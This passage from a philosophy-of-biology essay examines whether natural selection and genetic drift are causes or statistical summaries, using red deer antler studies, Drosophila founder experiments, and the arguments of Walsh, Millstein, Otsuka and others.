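The stags in the table resemble a real population on the Scottish island of Rum. Kruuk, Slate and colleagues (2002), in *Antler Size in Red Deer*, found that stags with larger antlers had greater lifetime breeding success after correcting for body size. The standardised selection gradient was 0.44 (standard error 0.18), so a stag whose antlers were one standard deviation larger than average had about 44% more breeding success than the average stag. The estimated heritability of antler mass was 0.33 (standard error 0.12).

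With these figures, antlers should have become larger. Multiplying 0.44 by 0.33 gives about 0.15 standard deviations per generation, which we halve because hinds have no antlers and pass on half of the genes. Over the study's nearly 30 years, or about four generations, the expected increase is roughly 0.3 standard deviations, but Kruuk and colleagues found no evolutionary response.

The expected rise is small and both estimates are uncertain, so the lack of change is only moderate evidence by itself. The stags' breeding values for antler size provide more direct evidence. An animal's breeding value is an estimate, based on its relatives, of how much the genes it can pass on add to or subtract from a trait. Stags with larger antlers bred more successfully, but Kruuk and colleagues found no evidence that stags with higher breeding values for antler size did.

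They suggest that a stag's nutrition may affect both its antlers and its success in fights over mates. Other work on Rum supports the link between nutrition and antlers. Schmidt, Stien and colleagues (2001), in *Antler length of yearling red deer is determined by population density, weather*, studied 581 yearling stags born between 1970 and 1996, and describe antler length at that age as depending largely on nutrition. Yearlings that grew antlers were about three times as likely to survive the winter as those that did not. It is more plausible that good nutrition causes both antler growth and survival than that the antlers keep the yearlings alive.

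Kruuk, Clutton-Brock and colleagues (2000) found no evidence of significant heritability in the total fitness of the same deer (*Heritability of fitness in a wild mammal population*). If calves inherit no tendency to leave many or few young, no trait can spread through selection, however closely it is associated with reproductive success, and Li's theorem would not apply.

### What a statisticalist can say

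Statisticalists can respond that the causes in these studies, such as a female widowbird choosing a mate or a stag winning a fight, belong to Darwinian selection, which Walsh and colleagues accept is causal. On this view, Andersson found out why some males had more nests, while the statisticalist thesis is about models of how trait frequencies change.

This is a fair response to the widowbird study, but the deer raise a problem for the models themselves. In the table, the average number of offspring for each antler size is the same in both versions, yet antlers evolve in only one. The model therefore needs more than differences in average offspring numbers. The statisticalist can reply that trait fitness is a growth rate, and that if only food matters, no antler size becomes more common. Stags with 600-gram antlers make up a quarter of the population in both generations. That is correct,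 but it means a geneticist cannot find a trait's fitness just by counting the offspring of the organisms that have it. She must either wait to see what those offspring are like or know something about why their parents were successful.

A stronger response is that she needs a better statistical model. Instead of antlers, she can apply the Price equation to *G*, the genes' contribution to antler size:

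expected change in mean antler size = Cov(*W*, *G*) / mean(*W*)

If only food matters, the covariance is zero and the equation gives no change. If antlers matter, the covariance is 50, and dividing by the mean of two offspring gives the correct rise of 25 grams. The calculation doesn't require knowing whether antlers cause reproductive success. It also gives the right forecast when a useless trait spreads along with a useful one, whereas a forecast based on whether the trait itself is useful would be wrong. Otsuka writes that biologists can remove the bias only by confirming that the trait's causal effect accounts for the whole correlation. For forecasting, "only" seems too strong.

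Causal knowledge is still necessary elsewhere. Geneticists estimate *G* from the resemblance between relatives, and the estimate will be wrong if relatives resemble each other because they graze on the same pasture. Choosing to track genes instead of antlers also depends on knowing that stags pass on their genes but not the effects of their diet. A statisticalist can describe all this as background that justifies the model, as in the earlier argument about autonomous explanations. But biologists cannot use the improved model to answer some of their questions. For example, removing every stag's antlers would change the pattern of breeding in one version of the table but not in the other, so biologists need to know which column is right to predict the result.

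### Defining selection by traits or by fitness

The genetic covariance can also be zero because two causes cancel out. In a case Sober discussed in 1984, type A is more vulnerable to disease, type B is more vulnerable to predators, and their overall chances of survival are equal. For example, suppose disease kills 30 of 100 A's and 10 of 100 B's, while predators kill 10 A's and 30 B's. Sixty of each type survive, so the frequencies stay the same. Sober still thought there was "a good deal of selecting going on". If a vaccine eliminated the disease, and the animals it saved also escaped the predators, 90 A's and 70 B's would survive.

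Whether selection occurs here depends on its definition. Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, distinguishes two families of definitions that philosophers have developed largely separately. On trait-centred definitions, versions of which Millstein, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Bruce Glymour have defended, selection occurs when differences in some trait cause differences in reproductive success. On fitness-centred definitions, which Brandon, Mills and Beatty, and Ramsey prefer, selection requires differences in overall vernacular fitness. Since A and B have the same overall ability, there is no selection between them on a fitness-centred definition. There is selection on a trait-centred definition, because resistance to disease and resistance to predators both affect reproductive success.

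Sober's writing supports both families. Lewens has pointed out that Sober sometimes uses "selection" to mean variation in fitness and sometimes to mean selection for a trait. The example of A and B uses the second sense, while Sober's later claim that variation in fitness causes evolution relies on the first.

Jeler argues that the trait-centred definition fits biological practice better, citing Candolin's 2004 laboratory study of water boatmen, which are aquatic insects. The males have a claw-like segment, the pala, on each front leg. When males competed for mates, larger bodies were an advantage and larger palae were a disadvantage. Because larger males tended to have larger palae, the two effects cancelled out, and males with large and small palae had similar mating success. The selection differential for pala size, which measures only the overall association, showed no net selection.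 The selection gradient, which estimates the effect of one trait while holding the other measured traits constant, showed selection against large palae. Biologists who study such cases describe them as opposing selection, and sometimes use this to explain why a trait stays the same.

The gradient is still a statistic, and whether it measures a cause depends on which other traits the biologist has included. In the red deer, the gradient was 0.44 even after a correction for body size, but nutrition may well have produced it. So the use of gradients shows that biologists want more from the models than a net rate of change, but not that the models are causal.

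Trait-centred definitions have their own difficulty when one trait has opposite effects. Candolin found that females preferred males with large palae, but that large palae were a disadvantage in competition with other males. If the two effects balance, changing the size of a male's palae makes no difference to his overall success, so palae size does not count as a cause under the simple interventionist test. Jeler's solution uses Woodward's notion of a contributing cause, which affects an outcome along one path when everything off that path stays fixed. If we enlarged a male's palae but kept his success against rivals the same, he would mate more often.

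Defenders of fitness-centred definitions could adopt Marshall Abrams's proposal that selection also occurs when frequencies stay the same because the types are equally fit. This would cover A and B, but Jeler objects that it would also count every trait with no effect on reproduction as under selection. Defenders could also accept that disease and predators are both killing animals but decline to call the result selection. Biologists would lose a useful word for such cases, but the two sides would agree on the facts about the animals.

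The choice between definitions affects what causalists have to prove. If selection means that differences in a trait cause differences in reproduction, then it is causal by definition, and Andersson's experiment is good evidence that it occurs. But statisticalists already accept such causes. If selection is variation in overall fitness, the claim that it causes trait frequencies to change is more contentious, and experiments on individual birds' tails will not establish it. Jeler notes that Walsh and colleagues define both of their kinds of selection by fitness. By their definitions, neither kind occurs between A and B, even though the two types are dying of different causes at different rates.

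A trait-centred definition also needs a rule about which properties count as traits. If "standing under the tallest tree" counted, a lightning strike that killed the stags under it would be selection against standing there, and it would be hard to find any case of drift. Jeler therefore limits traits to an organism's intrinsic properties, such as the size of its antlers, and to properties that depend on them in certain ways. Where a stag stands during a storm does not usually qualify.

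## Drift as a process and drift as sampling error

Four tosses of a fair coin give exactly two heads in 6 runs out of 16, on average, and four heads in 1 run out of 16. Matthen and Ariew hold that both results have the same explanation, which is that somebody tossed a fair coin four times. Four heads is more surprising, but nothing extra happened to the coin to produce it. They think populations are similar. People credit selection when trait frequencies match what fitness differences lead us to expect, and add drift as a second cause when they don't, although the same sorts of births and deaths produce both results.

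On this view, drift is sampling error, the gap between a result and its expected value that arises because populations are finite. Many causalists, such as Stephens, instead think drift is a process that occurs in populations whether or not it produces such a gap. Whether drift is a process is a separate question from whether it is a force.

### Two deaths

Matthen and Ariew imagine an animal with weak sight that falls off a cliff and an animal with keen sight that dies in a lightning strike. The fall causes the first death and the lightning causes the second. Matthen and Ariew argue that the second death does not call for a further cause called drift, though it is tempting to attribute the first death to selection and the second to drift.

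To apply the argument to a whole population, suppose 100 weak-sighted and 100 keen-sighted animals live in a place with cliffs and severe storms. The table gives invented figures for the deaths a biologist would expect in a season and the deaths that occur in each of two seasons.

| | Expected: weak | Expected: keen | Season 1: weak | Season 1: keen | Season 2: weak | Season 2: keen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
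| Falls | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Lightning | 5 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Survivors | 85 | 93 | 89 | 89 | 89 | 89 |

The expected share of keen-sighted animals among the survivors is 93/178, or about 52%. This forecast already allows for lightning, so a lightning death is not in itself a departure from it. In both seasons, however, the share stays at 50%, about two percentage points below the forecast.

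In season 1 lightning caused the shortfall by happening to hit more of the keen-sighted animals. In season 2 lightning killed exactly the expected number, and the whole shortfall came from falls, where eyesight matters. If drift is the shortfall, it has no distinctive cause common to both seasons. This supports Matthen and Ariew, but it also means that the word "drift" leaves out what caused the shortfall, which a biologist might want to know. Bourrat (2016), in *Explaining Drift from a Deterministic Setting*, objects that a purely statistical account of drift is ambiguous because several different physical processes fit it.

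### Indiscriminate sampling

The biologists who first wrote about drift mostly had physical events in mind. According to Millstein's *Genetic Drift* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A. C. and A. L. Hagedoorn described several such events in 1921. A few migrants may found a new population that lacks some of the old one's variety, a population may split in two, or "fate" may choose a small group of organisms to be the parents of the next generation. Sewall Wright added the sampling of gametes, which are eggs and sperm. An animal with one copy of *G* and one of *g* passes on one or the other to each of its young. If it has four young, the chance that all of them get *G* is 1 in 16, the same as the chance that a fair coin lands heads four times in a row.

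In 1984 the philosopher John Beatty described reproduction as a kind of sampling, in which some organisms in one generation become the parents of the next. The sampling is discriminate, and counts as selection, if physical differences between the organisms affect which of them become parents. Otherwise it is indiscriminate, and counts as drift. The usual illustration is an urn of coloured balls, where picking out the red ones is discriminate sampling and drawing blindfolded is indiscriminate. A small blindfolded draw can easily have a noticeably different mix of colours from the urn, but a large one seldom does.

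The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers the urn to the familiar examples of the coin toss and the lightning strike. It objects that the coin encourages people to think of only two possible outcomes, and that it is unclear what the "population" of tosses is. It also objects that lightning makes drift look rare and catastrophic, when biologists think drift occurs in every population. Scriven's version of the lightning example has another problem because it uses identical twins, and drift, like selection, needs heritable differences. Matthen and Ariew's animals do differ, so this objection doesn't apply to them. The urn is also imperfect, because balls have no offspring.

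Beatty noticed a problem with his own distinction. Even when sampling is discriminate, the fitter organisms sometimes do worse than the less fit. He was inclined to say that the more a result misrepresents the organisms' abilities, the more it is a matter of drift. But then there is no sharp line between selection and drift, and it becomes hard to say what biologists were arguing about when they disagreed over which mattered more. Since the 1950s, for example, they have disagreed about the land snail *Cepaea nemoralis*. Some populations have mostly yellow shells and others mostly brown, and biologists disagree over whether the colours suit different surroundings or the differences are due to chance.

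Millstein replied in 2002 that Beatty had mixed outcomes into a distinction between processes. On her account, drift is a process in which heritable physical differences are causally irrelevant to differences in reproductive success, and selection is a process in which they are relevant. The outcome does not change which process occurred. Falls in season 2 are still selection on eyesight, although the keen-sighted animals gained nothing. Lightning is drift in both seasons, including the one in which it killed five of each. The two processes can also produce the same result, which explains why the argument about the snails has been hard to settle.

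Her account is therefore compatible with the coin example. She agrees with Matthen and Ariew that two heads and four heads have the same explanation, and she calls the process behind both drift. Their argument works against the view that drift is an extra cause present only when the result is surprising.

The drawback is that Millstein's drift is no longer the quantity that geneticists calculate. On her account, the two-point shortfall in season 2 is an unlikely outcome of selection. Brandon, who defines drift as deviation from the expected result, objected that her definitions leave most real cases uncategorised. Millstein replied in *Selection vs. Drift* (2005), where she defined indiscriminate sampling as a process "in which physical differences between organisms are causally irrelevant to differences in reproductive success". It seems to me that the two definitions conflict less than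 they appear to, since Millstein's classifies what happens to organisms and Brandon's measures what happens to frequencies.

Matthen's *Drift and Statistically Abstractive Explanation* (2009) helps to explain why both definitions seem natural. Biologists appeal to drift in two sorts of situation. In the first, fitnesses differ and the result is improbable, as in both seasons above. In the second, fitnesses hardly differ, as with most changes to DNA and protein molecules, according to the neutral theory that Motoo Kimura proposed in 1968. Brandon's definition fits the first use and Millstein's fits the second. Plutynski's *Drift* gives a historical reason for the variety. Chance affects evolution in several ways, and biologists came to call them all drift partly because the processes have something in common and partly because biologists borrowed models and language from one level of biological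 organisation for use at another.

Statisticalists can interpret the snail dispute without a process called drift, as a disagreement over whether yellow and brown snails have different growth rates in different places. But the claim that the rates are equal is a causal claim if it means that colour makes no difference to which snails live. That claim then describes what Millstein calls indiscriminate sampling, and statisticalists who accept that Darwinian selection is causal have little reason to deny that indiscriminate sampling is too.

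### Why size should matter

Matthen (2010) maintains in *What Is Drift?* that selection and drift are statistical features of aggregates of individual events. He also asks why indiscriminate deaths should produce drift only in finite populations.

A causalist can explain why population size matters by saying that drift occurs in populations of every size, but its effects on frequencies cancel out when there are many organisms. If chance deaths remove 10% of a population of 100, evenly split between types A and B, the ten victims may well include seven of type A and three of type B. If they remove 10% of a similarly split population of a million, the two types will lose almost equal shares. Similarly, water molecules strike both a boat and a grain of pollen, but only the pollen visibly jitters. A statisticalist will point out that "cancel out" is a fact about averages, and that the individual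 collisions cause all the movement.

Drift also changes large populations. Suppose one organism in a million has a new neutral mutation each generation. In a population of 10,000 asexual organisms, new mutants appear a hundred times as often as in a population of 100, but each has only a hundredth of the chance of eventually taking over. These effects cancel, so in the long run neutral variants replace one another at the same rate in both populations, a well-known result of Kimura's. Each takeover is much slower in the larger population, but indiscriminate births and deaths change both.

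Matthen's question is sharpest for infinite populations. In *Infinite Population Models and Random Drift*, Abrams (2024) argues that nothing could evolve in one. Evolution is change in relative frequencies, and half of an infinite collection is as large as the whole, so the only frequencies that make sense there are 0 and 1. He thinks biologists use "infinite population" as a figure of speech for leaving out some effect of drift. Some models include drift in one part and leave it out in another. If Abrams is right, a causalist need not explain how indiscriminate sampling behaves in an infinite population. Matthen could still ask why the effect shrinks towards nothing as populations grow, and the answer would still be the one about averages.

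### Twenty founders or four thousand

Another way to show that drift is a cause is to change it and see what happens. In 1957 the geneticists Theodosius Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky published an experiment on the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. One of its chromosomes comes in several arrangements, which differ by reversed stretches. The experiment used flies of mixed Texan and Californian ancestry, in which two arrangements, Pikes Peak and Arrowhead, were equally common. The researchers set up ten cages with 4,000 founders each and ten with 20. The small groups soon bred up to fill their cages, so the main difference between the two sets was the number of founders.

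About a year and a half later, selection had made Pikes Peak less common in all twenty cages. Its frequency varied more among the cages with 20 founders, where it ranged from about 16% to 47%, than among those with 4,000, where it ranged from about 20% to 35%.

Reisman and Forber (2004), in *Manipulation and the Causes of Evolution*, use Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky's experiment to argue that drift is a cause of change in populations because it passes the interventionist test for causes. Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky manipulated the strength of drift by choosing the number of founders, and the spread of outcomes changed. Reisman and Forber make a parallel argument for selection.

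The statisticalist reply combines the complaint about the bachelor's wedding with Lange's point about population size and the laws of probability. Reducing the number of founders and finding a wider spread is like tossing a coin four times instead of four hundred and finding that the proportion of heads varies more. Statisticalists argue that the experimenter has not manipulated a cause called sampling error in either case.

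This is right about the founding draw. Twenty flies carry 40 copies of the chromosome, and random draws of 40 from an evenly divided pool have a standard deviation of about 0.08 in the frequency of either type, compared with less than 0.006 for the 8,000 copies carried by 4,000 flies. But the experiment went on for many generations after the draw, and the arithmetic of sampling does not determine what happened in them. Flies with one copy of each arrangement tend to do best, which pulls populations towards an intermediate frequency, and selection could have brought all twenty cages to much the same frequency. Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky's explanation was that a small group of founders carries an unrepresentative sample of the other genes, and that the course of selection on the two arrangements depends on those genes. They called their paper a study of the interaction between drift and selection.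 So the number of founders and the spread more than a year later are distinct, unlike the wedding and the end of bachelorhood, and the first made a difference to the second.

A better objection is that the experimenters manipulated the number of flies rather than drift itself. If "drift" means the spread of outcomes, then changing the number of flies affected drift, and the experiment shows that drift has a cause, not that drift is a cause. If "drift" means indiscriminate sampling, it occurred in both sets of cages, which differed in how many flies were sampled. Reisman and Forber need drift to be the variable that the experimenter sets, and the number of founders is that variable only if one agrees to call it the strength of drift.

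The number of founders does not explain why one cage with 20 founders ended near 16% and another near 47%. Interventionism doesn't require it to, because a cause only has to change the probability of its effect. Similarly, a worn rifle barrel causes shots to scatter even though it doesn't explain why a particular shot went left. The analogy is imperfect, though, because a worn barrel affects the flight of every bullet, while adding 3,980 flies to a cage need not affect the first 20 in any particular way.

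In *Can There Be Stochastic Evolutionary Causes?* (2007), Reisman and Forber respond to two challenges that someone who accepts their test for causes could still raise against the claim that drift passes it. They argue that both fail. In *Natural Selection and Drift as Individual-Level Causes of Evolution* (2018), Bourrat accepts manipulation as an important step but not as sufficient. Following Woodward, he also asks how invariant a relationship is, meaning how far it holds as conditions change. By that standard, he thinks the drift in Reisman and Forber's example is better understood as an individual-level cause.

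### A formula for the strength of drift

Otsuka offers the connection between processes and equations that he thought Millstein and her colleagues had left out. He measures the strength of drift by how much the change in a trait's average would vary if the same population could go through the same generation many times. With perfect inheritance, the variance of that change is

Var(change in mean *Z*) = Var(*Z*) × Var(*W*) / (*N* × mean(*W*)²)

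where *Z* is the trait, *W* is the number of offspring and *N* is the number of parents.

The formula comes from the Price equation, in which the change is Cov(*W*, *Z*) / mean(*W*). The covariance is the average, over the *N* parents, of the product of each parent's deviations from the mean in number of offspring and in trait value. If the trait has nothing to do with reproduction, and one parent's luck doesn't affect another's, these products average zero over many repetitions and have a variance of Var(*Z*) × Var(*W*). Averaging *N* independent products divides this variance by *N*, and dividing the covariance by mean(*W*) divides it again by the square of mean(*W*).

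Suppose a population has 50 A organisms and 50 B organisms that are equally fit. If A is scored as 1 and B as 0, Var(*Z*) is 0.25. If each of 100 places in the next generation goes to the offspring of a parent picked at random, the parents average one offspring each, with a variance of about 1. The change in the frequency of A then has a variance of 0.25/100, or 0.0025, and a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as in the earlier example with 100 survivors.

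The formula also shows that drift depends on Var(*W*) as well as population size. If every parent leaves exactly one offspring, Var(*W*) is zero and the population does not drift, even if it has only ten members. If a few parents leave most of the young, so that Var(*W*) is 4, a population of 100 drifts as much as a population of 25 in which Var(*W*) is 1. This fits Abrams's claim that drift can be absent even in a finite population.

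Otsuka then asks what produces the variance in offspring. In his causal model, *W* = *β* × *Z* + *V*, where *β* is the trait's effect on reproduction and *V* is everything else that affects it. Since *V* is independent of *Z*,

Var(*W*) = *β*² × Var(*Z*) + Var(*V*)

Changing how much *V* varies therefore changes the strength of drift. If the trait is skin thickness in a population of lizards, *V* might include attacks by predators and opportunities to mate. Suppose *β* is zero, Var(*Z*) is 1, and there are 100 lizards averaging two offspring each. If Var(*V*) is 2, the standard deviation of the change in mean thickness is about 0.07. If keeping some predators out reduces Var(*V*) to 1 without altering the average number of offspring, the standard deviation falls to 0.05. Keeping predators out would probably also raise that average, which would weaken drift further.

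The formula's derivation assumed that the trait has no effect on reproduction, so the *β*² term needs correcting when the trait does have one. The lizards' skins are fixed before the breeding season begins, so their effect on reproductive success is the same each time we imagine repeating the generation, and it belongs to the expected change. The scatter around that change comes almost entirely from *V*. This correction helps Otsuka because it removes the odd suggestion that stronger selection on a trait is itself a source of drift in it.

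Otsuka agrees with Millstein and her colleagues that indiscriminate processes underlie drift, with two reservations. First, a process is indiscriminate only with respect to a particular trait. Predators may catch thick-skinned and thin-skinned lizards alike but still catch slow ones more often, so their attacks are drift with respect to skin thickness and selection with respect to speed. Second, "indiscriminate" has to mean that the trait doesn't regulate the process, so that thick skin neither raises nor lowers a lizard's chance of being eaten.

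Otsuka thinks selection and drift look like mere outcomes only to people who concentrate on equations that describe outcomes, and that we can see the causes once we ask what the terms stand for. Statisticalists can accept his account of *V* fairly easily, because a predator's attack causes one lizard's death, just as lightning caused the keen-sighted animal's. The formula itself follows from probability theory, given the variances. Otsuka adds that the variance in offspring has identifiable sources in the lizards' lives, so a biologist who cites this variance to explain why one population drifts more than another may be referring to those sources.

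Population size (*N*) is harder to classify. Otsuka lists it among the factors that contribute to drift, but also holds that all the causes he has identified are properties of individuals. Population size is a property of the population, though, and the fly cage experiments suggest that changing it can affect the outcome.

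## Causes in individuals and causes in populations

The number of flies in a cage is a property of the whole population, and no single fly has it. Statisticalists doubt that selection, which geneticists also attribute to whole populations, causes anything beyond what happens to individual organisms. Their argument has three steps:

1. Trait frequencies change only through events in the lives of individual organisms, and the causes of those events act on individuals.
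2. Once the events have happened, the change in frequencies follows from them by arithmetic.
3. Nothing further needs to act on the population, so selection is not an additional cause.

Walsh and colleagues support the first step by listing the ways a trait frequency can change. If no organism's own traits change, the frequency can change only when organisms enter the population by birth or immigration, or leave it by death or emigration. Suppose a population has five A organisms and five B organisms. A hawk kills two B's, and one more A arrives from elsewhere. Six of the nine organisms are now A's, so the frequency of A has risen from 0.50 to 0.67. The deaths and the arrival have causes, but no further cause has to act on the frequency itself, because the new frequency follows arithmetically from those events. This is what statisticalists mean when they call selection a higher-order effect.

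They accept that the individual events can also explain the change, as they do for the peppered moths. But they think a population-genetic model represents only how the causes of those events are distributed among the types.

### Two particles and a drop of dye

Matthen and Ariew illustrated the argument in 2009 with two particles of equal mass in a container. The particles are moving apart at the same speed, so their centre of mass, the point midway between them, stays still. When one particle hits the wall and bounces back, the centre of mass starts to move at the same instant. No signal from the particle could cause this, because it would have to travel faster than light. The position of the centre of mass follows from the masses and positions of the particles, so whatever moves the particles is enough to move it.

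A centre of mass can have effects even though, as the example shows, it needs no push of its own. Loading bricks onto the roof of a van raises its centre of mass, which makes the van more likely to tip over on a bend. This would still be true if one described the forces on every part of the van instead. A causalist can say something similar about variation in fitness within a population.

The other illustration is Erwin Schrödinger's explanation of diffusion, from 1944. A drop of purple potassium permanganate spreads through water until all of the water is pale pink. Each molecule of dye moves at random. Schrödinger imagined placing a thin membrane in the water before the dye had spread evenly. If 1,000 molecules are near the membrane on the dense side and 100 on the other, and half of each group move towards it, 500 will hit it from one side and 50 from the other. Without the membrane, 450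 more molecules would cross towards the paler water than away from it, although each molecule is equally likely to move either way.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that there is no diffusive force beyond whatever moves the individual molecules, and that we can explain the spread of the dye from how the molecules are distributed, without knowing what moved each one. They think the same is true of selection.

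The dye example supports statisticalists less than the particle example does. The centre of mass depends on where the particles are at the same moment, whereas the 450 molecules cross after the dye has become unevenly distributed. Adding dye to the denser side makes more molecules cross, so the difference in concentration passes the interventionist test for a cause. A statisticalist may reply that this is only arithmetic, since more molecules on one side means more crossings from that side. But the arithmetic works only because the molecules keep moving at random, which is a fact about molecules. In frozen water the same difference in concentration would produce hardly any movement.

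### Why pressure can burst a balloon

Walsh and colleagues accept that some properties of whole collections are causes. For example, air pressure, which is the total force that the molecules exert on each unit of area, can burst a balloon. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit regard explanations that cite pressure as placeholders for explanations that cite molecules, but Walsh and colleagues count them as causal explanations in their own right. They think selection is different because births and deaths *entail* the change in trait frequencies, whereas the motions of the air molecules cause the balloon to burst without entailing it.

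This comparison is uneven. The motions of the rubber molecules entail the burst, because the burst consists of the rubber coming apart, but the motions of the air molecules don't. Births and deaths correspond to the tearing of the rubber, since the change in frequencies consists of them. The counterpart of air pressure is the earlier conditions that led to those births and deaths, such as the number of predators and the difference in how well A's and B's escape them. These conditions make it likely that A will become more common but don't entail it, because the B's might be lucky. If we compare earlier conditions with later results in both cases, selection passes the same test as pressure. A statisticalist can still insist that "selection", in the geneticist's sense, refers to the later result, which makes the disagreement partly about a definition.

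### Selection as something populations undergo

In *Natural Selection as a Population-Level Causal Process*, Millstein (2006) agrees with statisticalists that selection occurs in populations, but she rejects their claim that it is purely statistical. She shares Bouchard and Rosenberg's view that selection is causal, though not their view that it occurs in individuals. In her view, the heritable differences in ability that cause differences in reproductive success also change trait frequencies, unless the population is at equilibrium.

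On Millstein's account, selection can act in every generation on a population at equilibrium without changing its gene frequencies. Suppose that 200 newborn animals include 50 with two copies of *G*, 50 with two copies of *g*, and 100 with one of each. All of the mixed animals survive and half of the others die. The survivors number 25, 25 and 100, so the frequency of *G* is still 0.50, and random mating restores the original proportions in the next generation.

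Selection requires a difference in ability between at least two organisms, so a single beetle can't undergo it. Millstein discusses a field study of the montane willow leaf beetle that linked different versions of an enzyme to how well the beetles cope with heat and cold. Otsuka cites her case studies as evidence that field biologists work hard to find out how traits affect survival and reproduction. The studies are good evidence that such effects exist, but statisticalists can accept this, because each beetle copes with the cold individually.

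A stronger argument for population-level causes is that an organism's prospects can depend on what the rest of the population is like. In the earlier example of 20 males and 80 females that produce 200 young, the males average 10 offspring each. If there were 50 of each sex and the same number of young, they would average only four. A male with the same body would have different prospects in the two populations because the proportion of males differs. Otsuka treats environmental factors as properties of individuals because each individual experiences them. On that view, having few rivals is a property of each male. But this seems to differ only in wording from saying that the population contains few males.

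Stuart Glennan replied to Millstein in 2009 by distinguishing two kinds of cause. A cause *produces* an effect through a chain of physical interactions, as when a hawk kills its prey by striking it. Something is causally *relevant* to an effect if it makes a difference to whether or how the effect happens. Glennan thinks that properties of populations are causally relevant to evolution, but that only individual organisms produce anything.

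Millstein (2013), in *Natural Selection and Causal Productivity*, accepts the distinction but argues that selection is productive at the population level too. She uses Wesley Salmon's criterion that a process is causal if it can carry a mark. A car that scrapes a wall carries the scratch down the road, but a shadow that bends as it passes over the wall regains its shape on the other side. Walsh (2000) had used Salmon's ideas to argue that selection, like the shadow, is not a causal process.

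Populations do seem to carry marks. If a storm kills half the B organisms, their smaller share persists into the next generation, after the storm ends. But the centre of mass of two particles also keeps the motion it acquires when one of them hits the wall. Unless a centre of mass is a productive process too, which few people on either side would want to say, the ability to carry a mark isn't enough to make something a productive process.

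### Changing a whole by changing its parts

An epiphenomenon is a by-product that has no effects of its own. Shapiro and Sober argued in *Epiphenomenalism: The Do's and the Don'ts* (2007) that statisticalists had used the wrong test to decide that selection is one. They modelled the right test on an experiment by the nineteenth-century biologist August Weismann, who cut off the tails of mice for several generations and found that their young still grew normal tails. Short-tailed parents may tend to have short-tailed young, but only because they share hereditary material. Weismann changed the parents' tails without changing that material, and this did not affect the offspring's tails, so a parent's tail length is an epiphenomenon with respect to its offspring's tail length.

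To find out whether X causes Y, we should change X while holding fixed any common causes of X and Y, but not whatever X consists of. The temperature of a gas consists of the average energy of its molecules' motion, so nobody can raise the temperature while each molecule keeps moving exactly as before. That doesn't show that temperature has no effects. To test whether raising the temperature bursts a balloon, we should heat the gas inside it, which changes the molecules' motion and the temperature together.

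Shapiro and Sober think statisticalists make this mistake when they hold everything about the organisms fixed and ask what selection adds. Variation in fitness consists of facts about organisms, so changing the variation requires changing the organisms or their surroundings. In the earlier case of two types that die equally often from different causes, a vaccine against one cause created a difference in overall fitness, and the frequencies of the types then changed.

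This is a good reply to the claim that a property can't be a cause if it consists of smaller things. It is less helpful to someone who wants to show that the variation causes something the organisms do not. Any experiment that changes the variation also changes the organisms or their surroundings, so a philosopher who thinks all the causation is at the level of individuals can attribute the results to those changes. Shapiro and Sober don't need to rule out that explanation, because they don't think a large-scale cause has to compete with the small-scale causes it consists of.

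### Selection defined as evolution

Matthen and Ariew gave a different answer in 2009, defining natural selection as "evolution due to heritable variation in fitness". If selection is a kind of evolution, it can't cause evolution, just as a drowning is a death and so can't cause that death. The words "due to" suggest that heritable variation in fitness can still cause evolution, but Matthen and Ariew reject this because they think that such variation already is evolution, much as being unmarried is part of being a bachelor.

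This works if "fitness" means a type's actual growth rate. It doesn't work if "fitness" means the ability to survive and reproduce, because organisms with greater ability may be unlucky, or if it means an expected growth rate in a finite population, because the less fit type sometimes spreads.

Otsuka accuses Matthen and Ariew of changing the terms of the debate by defining selection as evolution. They credited this definition to Sober's *The Nature of Selection*, but he could not find it on the pages they cite. Biologists also usually use the word very differently. Kruuk and her colleagues reported selection for larger antlers in the red deer of Rum but no evolutionary response, which would make little sense if selection were evolution by definition.

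Shapiro and Sober distinguish selection as a process from selection as a product, and say that the process might cause evolution even if the product does not. Huneman (2012), in *Natural Selection: A Case for the Counterfactual Approach*, thinks that this begs the question, because statisticalists deny that selection is a causal process. He would be right if causalists only asserted that there is such a process, but Millstein says what she thinks it consists of, and statisticalists accept that organisms' abilities affect how many offspring they leave. Statisticalists can still reject the claim that variation in ability across a whole population is also a cause.

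### Models of individual lives

A causalist doesn't have to defend population-level causes. Otsuka restates the statisticalist argument as a syllogism in which evolutionary theory deals with properties of populations, those properties are causally inert, and the theory is therefore not causal. Philosophers of mind face a similar argument. If the activity of nerve cells is enough to make an arm move, and a decision depends entirely on that activity, the decision seems to have no causal role.

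The usual response in both fields is to argue that the larger-scale property is a cause after all. Shapiro and Sober argue this for fitness, Millstein for selection, and Reisman and Forber, using experiments, for both selection and drift. Bouchard and Rosenberg instead reject the premise that evolutionary theory deals only with populations. They identify selection with the way organisms cope with their surroundings, so selection is causal even though all of its causes act on individuals.

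Otsuka also rejects that premise. His causal graph for the breeder's equation describes how each member of the population develops, survives and reproduces. He concludes that the theory is causal whether or not populations have causal powers of their own, and that the comparison with the mind is a "red herring". He adds that a similar problem does arise when biologists ask whether a group's properties affect fitness in ways that its members' properties do not.

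Even so, the formula he derives from the graph includes a property of the population. The expected change in the average thickness of the lizards' skin is proportional to the genetic variance, Var(*G*), which no single lizard has. If all the lizards had the same genes, the expected change would be zero, even though thick skin would be just as useful to each of them. So the genetic variation in the population makes a difference to how it evolves.

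In 2018 McLoone used Otsuka's work to defend population-level causes. Bourrat takes the other side in *Evolution is About Populations, But Its Causes are About Individuals* (2019). Someone on Bourrat's side could point out that a variance just summarises how individuals differ, and that each lizard affects the next generation only through its own young. But pressure is also a sum of what individual molecules do, and Walsh and colleagues accept that pressure is a cause.

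### What would have happened otherwise

Huneman agrees with statisticalists that selection is not a further cause on top of what happens to individual organisms. But he thinks they wrongly assume that all causation consists of physical processes. He adopts a counterfactual account, based on the philosopher David Lewis's work, in which A causes B if B would not have happened without A. Physical processes take place among individuals, but the frequency of a trait in a population can depend counterfactually on what the trait is.

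He gives the example that one-dollar bills are usually more crumpled than hundred-dollar bills. The folds in a bill come from the transactions it has been through, and its value is not one of those transactions. But the particular transactions hardly matter, since the bill would be about as crumpled if it had been through the same number of different ones. If the one-dollar bills had been worth a hundred dollars, however, people would have given them as change less often, and they would have been smoother. So the value of the bills causes their condition in the counterfactual sense, although it is not a step in the process that crumples them.

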